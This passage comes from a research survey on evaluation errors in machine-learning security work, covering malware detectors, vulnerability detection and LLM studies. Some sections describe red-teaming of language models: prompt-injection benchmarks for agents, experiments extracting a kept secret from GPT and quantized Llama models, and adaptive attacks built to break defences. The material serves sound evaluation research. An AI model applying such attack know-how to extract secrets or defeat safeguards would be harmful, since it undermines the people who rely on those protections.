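*Spurious correlations* are accidental features of a dataset that correlate with the label. If most of the attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, an intrusion detector may learn to recognize a range of IP addresses instead of attacks. *Biased parameter selection* means that the final settings depend on the test set, as when a researcher picks the alarm threshold that works best on the test traffic. It is a special case of data snooping, but Arp and colleagues list it separately because it can easily inflate results. A researcher can avoid it simply by tuning on a separate validation set.

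Three pitfalls concern the evaluation. With *inappropriate baselines*, the researcher compares a new system with no others, or only with similar ones. A neural network for intrusion detection may beat other neural networks and still be no better than a simple statistical rule. With *inappropriate measures*, the researcher chooses a metric that doesn't show how well the system would work in practice. An ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, can look excellent for a detector that faces 100 harmless events for every attack, even though its precision is too low for practical use. With the *base-rate fallacy*, the researcher misinterprets a measure, rather than choosing the wrong one, by forgetting how rare attacks are.

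The last two concern deployment. *Lab-only evaluation* means that the researchers neither tested the system under realistic conditions nor discussed what would change under them. In website fingerprinting, for example, an eavesdropper uses patterns in encrypted traffic to guess which site a person is visiting. Researchers have often tested such attacks on a fixed list of sites over a short period, but real users also visit other sites. An *inappropriate threat model*, in this list of errors, means that the researchers ignored attacks on the learning system itself. A malware author might alter a program until the detector no longer flags it, or plant misleading examples in the training data.

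| Pitfall | Papers labelled "present", of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 18 |
| Data snooping | 17 |
| Lab-only evaluation | 14 |
| Inappropriate measures | 10 |
| Spurious correlations | 6 |
| Inappropriate baselines | 6 |
| Inappropriate threat model | 5 |
| Label inaccuracy | 3 |
| Biased parameter selection | 3 |
| Base-rate fallacy | 3 |

The reviewers also labeled a pitfall as partly present when it affected only some of the experiments or when the researchers had dealt with part of the problem. Counting these cases raises sampling bias to 27 papers and data snooping to 22. The count rises most for inappropriate threat models, which are seventh in the table but at least partly present in more than half of the papers. Many researchers apparently gave some thought to attacks on their own system, but not enough. Every paper had at least three pitfalls in whole or in part, and the papers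 discussed only 22% of the instances.

### How the reviewers worked and what the authors replied

Arp and colleagues skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and picked 30 in which machine learning is prominent. Six of the 30 are about malware detection. Network intrusion, vulnerability discovery and website fingerprinting are the subjects of four papers each, and the rest cover topics ranging from social network abuse to cheating in online games. They call the selection representative, but they did not draw it at random and concede that it is not entirely free from bias.

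Six researchers who had published on machine learning at these conferences reviewed the papers. Two read each paper independently, and a third joined the discussion to settle disputes. They looked only at the paper, its appendices, and any data or code that came with it. They revised the definitions twice and went back over the reviews they had finished. Their agreement before settling disputes was 0.83 by Krippendorff's alpha, just above the 0.80 that usually counts as reliable.

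When in doubt, the reviewers chose the milder label. They also counted a pitfall as absent if the researchers had corrected for it or narrowed their claims to allow for it. If a paper gave too little information to judge, the reviewers recorded the pitfall as unclear and did not count it. This happened most with biased parameters, spurious correlations and data snooping, because many papers do not describe how the researchers tuned the system, why it makes its decisions, or how they split the data. The count of three papers with biased parameters is therefore a minimum.

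Arp and colleagues then wrote to 135 authors of the 30 papers. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the papers. All but one agreed that the survey helped to raise awareness, but their agreement with the reviewers about particular pitfalls in their own papers averaged only 63%. All accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall. They accepted 2.77 on average, whereas the reviewers had found at least three in every paper.

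The authors more readily saw problems in the field as a whole. In 92% of responses, they called lab-only evaluation frequent in security papers, and in 77% they called the base-rate fallacy frequent, which the reviewers had found fully present in only three papers. (These percentages, and the average of 2.77, all match multiples of one thirteenth, so they probably describe 13 papers and not 49 people.) The authors were less certain about remedies. When asked whether data snooping is easy to avoid, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed, which Arp and colleagues took as a sign that researchers do not yet share one understanding of the term.

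### Nine pitfalls in research on language models

Evertz and colleagues searched four security conferences and four software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024. Keyword searches returned more than 1,000 candidates, and they kept all 72 in which a language model was essential to a contribution on security or safety. Some of these papers use language models for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities in code, and others study how to attack or protect the models.

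The most common pitfall was *model ambiguity*, where a paper does not identify the model precisely enough for others to test the same one. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several snapshots, and people run open models at different levels of quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights). Under the reviewers' strict rule, a paper had the pitfall in full if it left out the model's exact name, its snapshot or commit, or its quantization level, unless the gap affected only some of the models or only one version existed. The pitfall was present in 53 papers and partly present in 9, and none of these 62 discussed it. Anyone who compares rankings from two such papers cannot be sure that the same name refers to the same model.

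*Data leakage* means that a model was trained on the test items, or on other information it would not have in practice. Most developers of commercial models do not disclose their training data, so the reviewers often had to infer leakage from dates. They labelled leakage "likely present" if the test set had been online before the model's training-data cutoff.

The *surrogate fallacy* is a claim about models that the researchers did not test. For example, they might try an attack on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and claim that it works on GPT models too. The reviewers marked the fallacy as fully present only when the claim was explicit. They counted a vague statement about what "LLMs" cannot do as partial, which may be why partial cases outnumber full ones.

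*Context truncation* happens when an input is longer than the model can process at once and the software cuts off the rest. In one real vulnerability in the PostgreSQL database, the faulty line begins 692 tokens (words or fragments of words) into the function, so a detector limited to 512 tokens never receives that line.

*Prompt sensitivity* means that the results may depend on the wording of a prompt that the researchers did not vary or adapt. Models differ in the formats and instructions they respond to best, so giving every model the same prompt may favor some over others. A robustness test whose only instruction is "You are a helpful AI assistant" may give a wrong estimate of how well a model could resist attacks with proper instructions.

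The remaining four pitfalls were less frequent:

- *Spurious correlations* have the same meaning as before. A vulnerability detector may react to variable names and not to the logic of the code.
- *Data poisoning* means training on material from the internet without checking it, for instance on code from GitHub, where an attacker can upload examples with hidden flaws.
- *Label inaccuracy* now refers to labels that a language model assigns and no person checks, as when an LLM judge alone decides whether a jailbreak worked.
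- *Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety that can follow when a model trains on the output of other language models. The reviewers marked the pitfall wherever a paper trained a model on such data, whether or not quality had suffered. It did not apply to 27 papers, because they trained no model.

| Pitfall | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Sum, of 72 | Discussed in the paper | Reviewer agreement (κ) |
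|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | 53 | 9 | – | 62 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Data leakage | 15 | 5 | 27 | 47 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Surrogate fallacy | 14 | 19 | 1 | 34 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Context truncation | 14 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 13 | 5 | 5 | 23 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Spurious correlations | 4 | 1 | 17 | 22 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Data poisoning | 3 | – | 17 | 20 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Label inaccuracy | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 0.72 |
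| Model collapse | 10 | – | – | 10 | 0 | 0.43 |

(A dash means that Evertz and colleagues mention no such cases.)

Each of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall, in whole or in part. Model ambiguity alone affected 62 of them, so this result depends heavily on the strict rule about model names and versions. Evertz and colleagues report that the papers discussed 15.7% of the pitfalls. The counts in the table give 16.0% (41 of 257).

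The counts are more reliable than the percentages printed beside them, which do not always match. Evertz and colleagues report 8 out of 72 papers as 15.3%, but the correct figure is 11.1%. They give the share of papers with data leakage as 65.2% in one place and 57% in another, and the share with context truncation as 33.3% and 28%.

Two of the fifteen reviewers labelled each paper independently, then discussed their differences. A larger group settled the 25 of 648 judgements on which a pair could not agree. The last column of the table shows the pairs' agreement before discussion, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement is lowest for data leakage and the surrogate fallacy, which have the second and third highest counts. The nine values average 0.50, not the 0.55 that Evertz and colleagues report. Another pair of reviewers might well have settled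 on different final labels.

The number of pitfalls also varied by subject. Papers on repairing vulnerabilities had an average of 2.5 of the nine pitfalls fully present, compared with 1.4 for papers on fuzzing (feeding a program many unusual inputs until it fails).

### What carried over and what language models added

Three pitfalls appear on both lists with much the same meaning: label inaccuracy, spurious correlations, and data snooping, which Evertz and colleagues call data leakage. The main change is that they are now harder to check for. Researchers who train a malware detector split the data themselves, and a reader can often find a mistake in the description or the code. Researchers who test a commercial language model usually don't know what data it was trained on. This is probably one reason why the reviewers confirmed data snooping in full in 17 of the 30 older papers, but confirmed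 data leakage in only 15 of the 72 newer ones and suspected it in another 27.

The older list already included data poisoning among the attacks that a good threat model should cover. Evertz and colleagues made it a separate pitfall because language models need more internet text than anyone can inspect. Their version is narrower, since it does not cover inputs that an attacker designs to deceive a trained model.

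Prompt sensitivity is related to biased parameter selection, because a prompt is a setting that a researcher can tune. The usual mistake in the older papers was to tune settings on data that should have been held out. In the newer papers, it is to do almost no prompt tuning. A researcher who tries to fix this by running 20 prompts on the test set and reporting the best result repeats the older mistake.

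The surrogate fallacy resembles sampling bias, but the unrepresentative sample consists of models rather than data. A few small open models stand in for a population that includes much larger commercial ones.

Model ambiguity, context truncation and model collapse have no real counterpart among the ten older pitfalls. Model ambiguity, for example, can arise when a vendor changes a hosted model between experiments but keeps its name, whereas researchers who train their own detector know which version they tested.

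The newer list, in turn, leaves out inappropriate baselines, inappropriate measures, the base-rate fallacy and lab-only evaluation. Evertz and colleagues wanted to add to the earlier catalogues, not repeat them, so their reviewers did not look for these four errors, and researchers may still be making them. The agent evaluations described earlier can suffer from pitfalls on both lists. For example, a benchmark's attack success rate may depend on an unchecked LLM judge and an unnamed model snapshot, and the benchmark may also report F1 where a constant baseline does well.

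### Surveys that include papers from 2025 and 2026

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Security researchers use it to train programs that defend a network or search a website for vulnerabilities, usually in a simulation. The authors selected 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 out of 1,603, based on subject and on either the venue's standing or the number of citations. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls and agreed on 81.5% of the labels (kappa 0.71). Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

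The most common pitfall was failing to show that training had run long enough for the program's behaviour to settle. It was fully present in 28 of the 66 papers and partly present in 19. Thirty-eight papers did not examine how much results vary between training runs, and 6 did so only in part, so a single lucky run can pass for a better method. Twenty-three papers did not account for change in the security problem, and 13 did so only in part, most often because the simulated attacker or other participants always behaved the same way.

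One of the 11 pitfalls is failing to show clearly that learning was responsible for the success. It appeared in 15 papers and partly in 18 more. The actions the researchers made available might have been so powerful that a program choosing among them at random would have done nearly as well. McFadden and colleagues recommend running such a program as a check, which is similar to using the constant baselines in the previous sections.

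No comparable survey has checked papers on agent safety against a list of pitfalls, but *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) counts what such papers report. Its collection, which now extends to papers from 2026, includes 86 papers on threats to agents. In 66 of these, the main result is an attack success rate or a similar score. Only 19 of the 66 also report utility under the same attack, and only 14 of the 86 report how many tokens or how much time the attack takes.

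Attack success rates measure different events. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, reports that attacks divert the agent in up to 85.7% of cases but reach the attacker's final goal in 16.7%. Another paper could cite either number as "the" attack success rate on WASP. Two other studies both report an average attack success rate of 84.30%, one across 13 models and the other across three application areas, but the match is a coincidence because they count different things.

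The 86 papers use 124 benchmarks and datasets, and 93 of them appear in only one paper each. Of the other 31, only four were made specifically for agent security: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, and BrowserART, which tests agents that operate a web browser. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that nobody can rank two defences against injection from the published numbers without rerunning both.

The benchmarks also concentrate on two routes of attack. Of the 25 papers in the collection that mainly measure vulnerabilities, 14 test attacks through tool results and 9 through the user's request. One tests attacks on an agent's long-term memory, and none tests attacks through messages between agents. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation, and here it extends across a whole field. A model that ranks first on every one of these benchmarks may still be easy to attack through its memory.

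Comparison is similarly difficult when agents do security work and are not themselves the target. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and found that their evaluations often could not be compared.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The totals depend heavily on what reviewers do when a paper leaves out information. Arp and colleagues did not count a pitfall that they could not confirm. Evertz and colleagues counted it as "likely present" if the circumstances suggested it, and 74 of the 257 cases in their table have this label. Without those cases, the average falls from 3.6 pitfalls per paper to 2.5. Data leakage drops from 47 papers to 20, well behind the surrogate fallacy with 33, and data poisoning drops from 20 papers to 3.

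The "likely" cases also affect the finding that researchers rarely discuss their pitfalls. Only one of the 74 is discussed in its paper, as far as the published counts show. Leaving them out raises the share of pitfalls discussed from 16% to 22%, the same as in the older survey. The 16% figure for language-model papers is therefore weak evidence that their authors are less open about limitations.

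Counting partial cases makes a similar difference. The average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper in the survey by McFadden and colleagues falls to 3.0 if only fully present pitfalls count. Every paper had at least three pitfalls in the survey by Arp and colleagues, at least one in that by Evertz and colleagues, and at least two in that by McFadden and colleagues. These minimums cannot show whether research has improved, because the surveys also used lists of different lengths and definitions of different strictness.

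Small differences within one survey mean little. If the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed were a random sample, finding an error in 3 of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The survey gives good evidence that sampling bias was more common than the base-rate fallacy, but not that spurious correlations, with 6 papers, were more common than label inaccuracy, with 3.

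None of the surveys can show how often an error changed a conclusion. The reviewers in the survey by Evertz and colleagues asked whether a pitfall could reasonably have influenced the results, which is a much weaker condition. A paper that omits its model's quantization level may still report correct numbers. Data leakage may raise all models' scores by the same amount and leave their order intact, or it may help only one model and put it first, but the paper would get the same label in either case.

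A "likely" error may not have occurred. Evertz and colleagues asked seven language models to complete items from a well-known public collection of software vulnerabilities, and none reproduced any of them. This does not prove that the models never trained on those items, but it shows how uncertain it can be to infer from dates that they did. Researchers have to repeat the work with and without an error to learn how it affected the result.

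## Experiments that isolate one error

Both of the larger pitfall surveys include experiments that isolate one error. Arp and colleagues reran published detectors in four areas of security, and Evertz and colleagues ran tests with language models. The cleanest experiments change only one thing. Several well-known ones do not quite achieve this, so their results need more careful interpretation.

### Malware from one app store, harmless apps from another

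Researchers often take Android apps from AndroZoo, a public archive that collects them from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by ten or more antivirus products come from Chinese markets. This imbalance causes the sampling bias described earlier.

Arp and colleagues built two datasets to measure the effect, both containing the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first adds 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina, and the second adds 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. On each dataset, they trained a linear support vector machine with the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. This simple classifier gives each feature of an app a weight and adds up the weights.

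| | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Arp and colleagues report that recall fell by 12.2% and 16.9% in relative terms, or 11.8 and 14.9 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed, because ten of every eleven apps are harmless and a program that labeled every app harmless would score 0.91.

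The address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the store, and this stopped helping once the malware came from Google Play too.

The result is probably not due to malware on Google Play being harder to detect. Chinese malware was easy to find only when the harmless apps came from another store. In an appendix to the same paper, Arp and colleagues took all the apps from a single market, and Drebin's recall was 0.80 on Anzhi and 0.76 on AppChina, lower than the 0.85 on Google Play.

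Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran a harsher test. They trained five detectors on data in which the harmless apps came from one group of markets and the malware from another. F1 was between 0.81 and 0.94 on test data with the same arrangement, but fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 when they swapped the two groups of markets in the test data.

In their results, the error also changed the ranking of the detectors. When all apps came from Google Play, a detector called MalScan had the highest F1 of the five, 0.84, compared with 0.78 for Drebin. When the harmless and malicious apps came from different markets, Drebin benefited from the artefact and rose to 0.90, while MalScan fell to 0.81, the lowest of the five. Scores varied by less than 0.03 between repeated samples, so the reversal between MalScan and Drebin is unlikely to be noise.

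### Training on the future

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how ignoring dates affects an evaluation. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malicious. The usual method at the time was tenfold cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Because the split ignores dates, the training data often include later relatives of the malware in the test set.

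Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. The F1 scores of both detectors fell, Drebin's from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. The detectors in the time-ordered test also had far fewer apps to learn from, so losing knowledge of future apps doesn't explain the whole drop.

The same experiment shows how one error can hide another. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, the time-ordered F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.96, so the damage seemed to disappear. But a program that flags every app would score 0.95 on such a test set.

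*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from five years. It compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The two were nearly tied in the random split, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84, but Drebin was clearly better in time order, scoring 0.47 to DeepDrebin's 0.36.

Even when the data are in the right order, detector rankings can still change with the training year and the dataset. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years, and summarised each detector's F1 over the test year. On one dataset, Drebin beat MalScan by 0.71 to 0.45 when trained on 2014 data, but MalScan beat Drebin by 0.83 to 0.80 when trained on 2017 data. A paper could have reported any one of these splits without violating time order. Averaged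 over the four splits, Drebin scored 0.72 and DeepDrebin 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10. On a second dataset, DeepDrebin was ahead by 0.90 to 0.88.

Newer work still finds large losses over time. *McNdroid* (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013, and all of them did much worse on apps from later years, though not always worst on those from the most distant years. *Moirae* (2026) reports that one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but 62% accurate on apps from 2021. Its own system of AI agents, which did not train on labelled apps, stayed between about 87% and 92%. That comparison may contain a subtler form of the same error. If the models behind the agents were trained on text published after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test.

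### Complex detectors and simple baselines

In two of their four case studies, Arp and colleagues ran a much simpler method on the same data and compared the results, instead of removing an error from the data.

One of these experiments concerns VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. Its dataset has 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labeled "vulnerable". Arp and colleagues found that some buffer sizes (the amount of memory a program reserves) occur almost only in safe snippets. A size of 32, for example, appears 116 times, 115 of them in safe snippets.

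They then trained a support vector machine on runs of three neighbouring tokens, which ignores the overall order of the code. At a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker, which has 18 times as many parameters, found 81.8%. The area under the ROC curve was almost the same for both, 0.986 for the support vector machine and 0.984 for VulDeePecker, so reporting only that measure would have hidden the difference.

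This is good evidence that the dataset did not require a neural network. The evidence that VulDeePecker exploits buffer sizes is weaker. Preprocessing replaces every number in the snippets with a placeholder such as INT0, so the network never receives the actual sizes. Arp and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the tokens that influenced the network most, which included these placeholders, brackets and commas. They did not remove the suspicious sizes and test again. The placeholders also make detection harder, since a detector often cannot tell whether data will overflow a buffer without knowing the buffer's size.

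In the other comparison, Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, which detects intrusions in network traffic, against a boxplot, a textbook method for finding outliers. Kitsune computes 115 features for every packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to a thirteenth. The test data cover 119 minutes of traffic on a network of three PCs and nine internet-connected devices, during which the Mirai botnet infects the network. For the boxplot, they counted the packets in each ten-second window and raised an alarm if the count was far outside the range seen in clean traffic.

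With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the boxplot caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack is easy to detect in this recording because it changes the volume of traffic drastically, and all harmless activity seems to stop when it begins, after 74 minutes. Arp and colleagues argue that a test this easy cannot justify Kitsune's complexity. They do not recommend the boxplot for real networks, where an infection might account for a tiny share of the traffic.

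### Templates in source code

The fourth case study is about identifying programmers from their coding style. Researchers often use solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, because all participants solve the same problems. The 2017 data contain 1,632 files by 204 authors, each of whom solved eight problems. Contestants work against the clock, so most paste a personal template into every file, including functions the program never calls. A classifier can identify authors by their templates while learning little about their style.

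Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code, and tested two published methods. When they deleted it from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48% for both. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was 6% and 7% lower than at the start. (They do not state whether these are percentage points or relative changes.)

The 48% measures how heavily the original classifiers relied on templates. It overstates how much the templates inflated the methods' apparent ability, because those classifiers had no chance to learn anything else. The 6% and 7% are better estimates of that inflation, at least for contest code. Here the error exaggerated a real ability, since both methods could still identify most authors without the unused code.

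### Duplicates, leaked test items and wrong labels

Collections of vulnerable code have several faults at once. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) examined four such collections and found that 17% to 99% of the entries were duplicates. In the collections of real-world code, 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels were wrong.

*R+R* (Yadav, 2025) isolated the effect of items shared between the training and test sets on VulRepair, a model that writes fixes for vulnerable code. Removing the shared items from the training set lowered accuracy from the reported 44% to an average of 9%. Removing them from the test set instead lowered it to 13%. Most of the reported success had come from items the model had trained on.

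Evertz and colleagues trained CodeT5+, a small language model for code, to detect vulnerabilities in three public datasets, then trained further copies with part of the test set deliberately added to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. The experiment measures the effect of a known leak, but it cannot show whether a commercial model has trained on a given test set.

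The effect of wrong labels is harder to isolate in real collections because nobody has a fully corrected copy to compare with. In an appendix, Arp and colleagues therefore flipped 9.7% of the labels in Drebin's training data at random. They report that F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.73, and that an automatic method for finding suspicious labels brought it back to 0.93. However, the precision and recall printed beside these figures would give F1 scores of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.87. By either set of scores, the wrong labels did serious harm and the repair undid most of it, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

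*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a newer collection designed to fix all of these faults together. It has stricter labels, no duplicates and a split by date. The paper compared it with an older collection, BigVul. When the code model StarCoder2 was trained on BigVul, it had an F1 of 68% on BigVul's own test set and 3% on PrimeVul's. When it was trained on PrimeVul, its F1 on PrimeVul's test set was 18%.

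The fall from 68% to 3%, often cited as the effect of bad data, doesn't show which repair mattered most, because the labels, duplicates and time order all changed between the two tests. The share of vulnerable functions may also have changed; it is only about 3% in PrimeVul and directly affects F1. The 18% is the fairer comparison, because the model was trained on data like the test data, but it doesn't isolate one repair either.

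*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares detectors on a version of PrimeVul that pairs each vulnerable function with its patched counterpart. Because the two functions are nearly identical, it is harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the project or the general look of the code.

### Functions that do not fit

Evertz and colleagues also examined context truncation, but only by measuring the length of functions. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection in their survey, eight used at least one model that can read no more than 512 tokens. The share of vulnerable functions that exceeded 512 tokens was 42% in the Devign dataset, 52% in DiverseVul and 65% in PrimeVul. Across the three datasets, the share was about half. Pooling the counts gives 50.5%, while the paper reports an average of 49.3% in its text and 52.8% in its table.

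They did not compare a detector's results on full and shortened functions, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. It could be smaller than these percentages suggest, because the faulty line may lie within the first 512 tokens. It could also differ between models. A model with a longer input limit might beat a better one only because it receives the whole function.

### Snapshots and compressed models

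Evertz and colleagues tested the effect of model ambiguity by repeating a published method for detecting hateful posts on the social network X. The original paper identified its model only as GPT-4, so they ran the method with three models that the name might refer to.

| Snapshot | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 87.1% | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 95.5% | 41.0% | 77.2% |
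| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88.1% | 61.5% | 82.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful, of which the three snapshots found 128, 64 and 96. Differences that large are not due to chance, and seem to come mainly from what each model counts as hateful. For example, one post crudely abused an unvaccinated person. The annotators and the oldest snapshot labelled it hateful, while GPT-4.1 identified the insult but did not classify it as hatred of a group. Evertz and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

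The three models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, are also separate products. The experiment therefore measures how much results differ among the models a vague name could refer to, not how much one product changes when its vendor updates it.

A second experiment comes closer to that. Evertz and colleagues told each model to keep a key secret, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attack success rates (ASRs) were 4.6% and 16.1% for two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 9.6% and 8.1% for two snapshots of GPT-4. So whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 depended on which snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested. Other differences between snapshots were too small to matter much. The three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo all had ASRs between 1.8% and 2.3%, a spread that chance alone could produce.

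The same attacks gave these ASRs for quantized (compressed) and uncompressed copies of open models from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke:

| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
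| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. That holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's copy of Llama 2 had its lowest attack success rate when compressed to 2 bits. One possible reason is capability confounding, since a badly degraded model may be unable to repeat a secret correctly even when it complies with the attack.

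The choice of distributor mattered as much as the number of bits. At 4 bits, Llama 2 was safer than CodeLlama whenever both copies came from the same distributor. But a researcher who took Llama 2 from TheBloke and CodeLlama from Ollama would have found the opposite, with an ASR of 29.6% for Llama 2 and 15.5% for CodeLlama. Readers could not spot this problem if the researcher reported only "4-bit" and did not name the distributors.

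The same tables are relevant to the surrogate fallacy. Ollama's uncompressed Llama 2 and CodeLlama have the same number of parameters and come from the same company, yet one leaked the secret three times as often as the other. So there is little reason to expect a result from either to hold for a much larger commercial model.

### Training on generated code

In their last experiment, Evertz and colleagues studied model collapse. They trained a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, on 50,000 samples of Python. They then trained a new model on the same number of samples generated by the first, and repeated this process for ten generations. For each generation, they computed the perplexity of the output, which is how improbable the text is under the first model. Both the average perplexity and its spread rose from generation to generation.

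The experiment bears only indirectly on security, because Evertz and colleagues did not check whether the later code ran correctly, contained more vulnerabilities or led to a worse detector. Code can be improbable to one model without being wrong. Each generation of the model was also trained only on the previous generation's output, whereas a typical paper with this pitfall trains a model once on generated data. The experiment makes gradual damage plausible but does not estimate the harm in the ten surveyed papers.

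### Effect sizes and claimed progress

Many of these effects are larger than the differences that papers present as progress. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) tested five code models on PrimeVul. The best, UniXcoder, had an F1 of 20.7% and the worst, StarCoder2, had 17.1%, a range of 3.6 points. In the experiment with CodeT5+, leaking a fifth of the test set added 8 to 11 points, more than twice that range.

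Weissberg and colleagues also trained a classifier on 23 simple counts, such as the number of loops, function parameters and pointer operations. Its F1 was 20.3%. UniXcoder scored 0.4 points higher, a difference well within the variation between runs. The simple classifier ranked first by area under the precision-recall curve. The problem of inappropriate baselines therefore also appears on a dataset built much more carefully than VulDeePecker's.

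In the malware experiments, Drebin led DeepDrebin by 0.01 when the data was split randomly. Putting the data in time order lowered Drebin's score by 0.38 and DeepDrebin's by 0.48, so the random split had inflated DeepDrebin's score more. In the experiments with app markets and GPT-3.5 snapshots, the order of two systems reversed. These reversals are the strongest evidence in this literature that methodological errors can change which system looks best.

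These experiments do not show how often this happens. Arp and colleagues chose their four cases from areas in which they had themselves published, and they call the selection biased. Evertz and colleagues describe their results both as examples of plausible mechanisms and as lower bounds on the impact, but nothing in the design supports calling them lower bounds. Researchers who want to demonstrate a problem have reason to choose a case where it is easy to see, so a typical effect could well be smaller. Evertz and colleagues also left four of their nine pitfalls untested.

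Most of the models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, CodeT5+ and UniXcoder are far behind current systems, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model finds vulnerabilities or keeps a secret. A duplicate in the test set or an unnamed model snapshot can distort a comparison between new models too, but the size of the distortion may be quite different.

These studies don't show how many published conclusions would reverse, because none of them drew a random sample of papers, corrected the errors in each and repeated the experiments.

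## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

The detectors and language models in these experiments faced fixed test items, but real attackers can change an attack that fails. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular system or defence under test. Tests with adaptive attacks often give much higher attack success rates (ASRs) than benchmarks do, and they can rank defences differently.

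### A maximum over attackers

A threat model allows the attacker a set of possible attacks, *A*. Each attack *a* has its own success rate on a given set of cases, ASR(*a*). An attacker who can choose will pick the best one, so the number that matters to a defender is

worst-case ASR = the maximum of ASR(*a*) over all *a* in *A*.

A benchmark tries only a few of the permitted attacks, usually ones that worked on older models. The strongest permitted attack may not be among them, so apart from sampling and scoring errors, the benchmark's attack success rate is a lower bound on what the strongest permitted attacker could achieve. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice, where many attackers are unskilled or in a hurry.

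Adding random test cases helps very little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may succeed.

Lower bounds are also weak evidence of how models rank. Suppose old attacks succeed 2% of the time against model J and 10% against model K, while the best new attacks succeed 60% of the time against J and 20% against K. Both old figures are correct lower bounds, but they rank J as more secure than K when it is less secure. This could happen if J's developer had trained it on the benchmark's attacks or similar ones.

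Researchers first learned the need for adaptive testing from work on adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because other researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defences rested on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. One recurring problem was gradient masking, where a defence disrupts the calculation that a standard attack uses to search for harmful inputs, but a different search can still find them. The guide therefore tells developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as they can to break it. To keep tests fair, an attack that goes beyond the stated threat model does not count as a break.

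A defence can fail even after its developers have tried to break it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

### One model against old and new attacks

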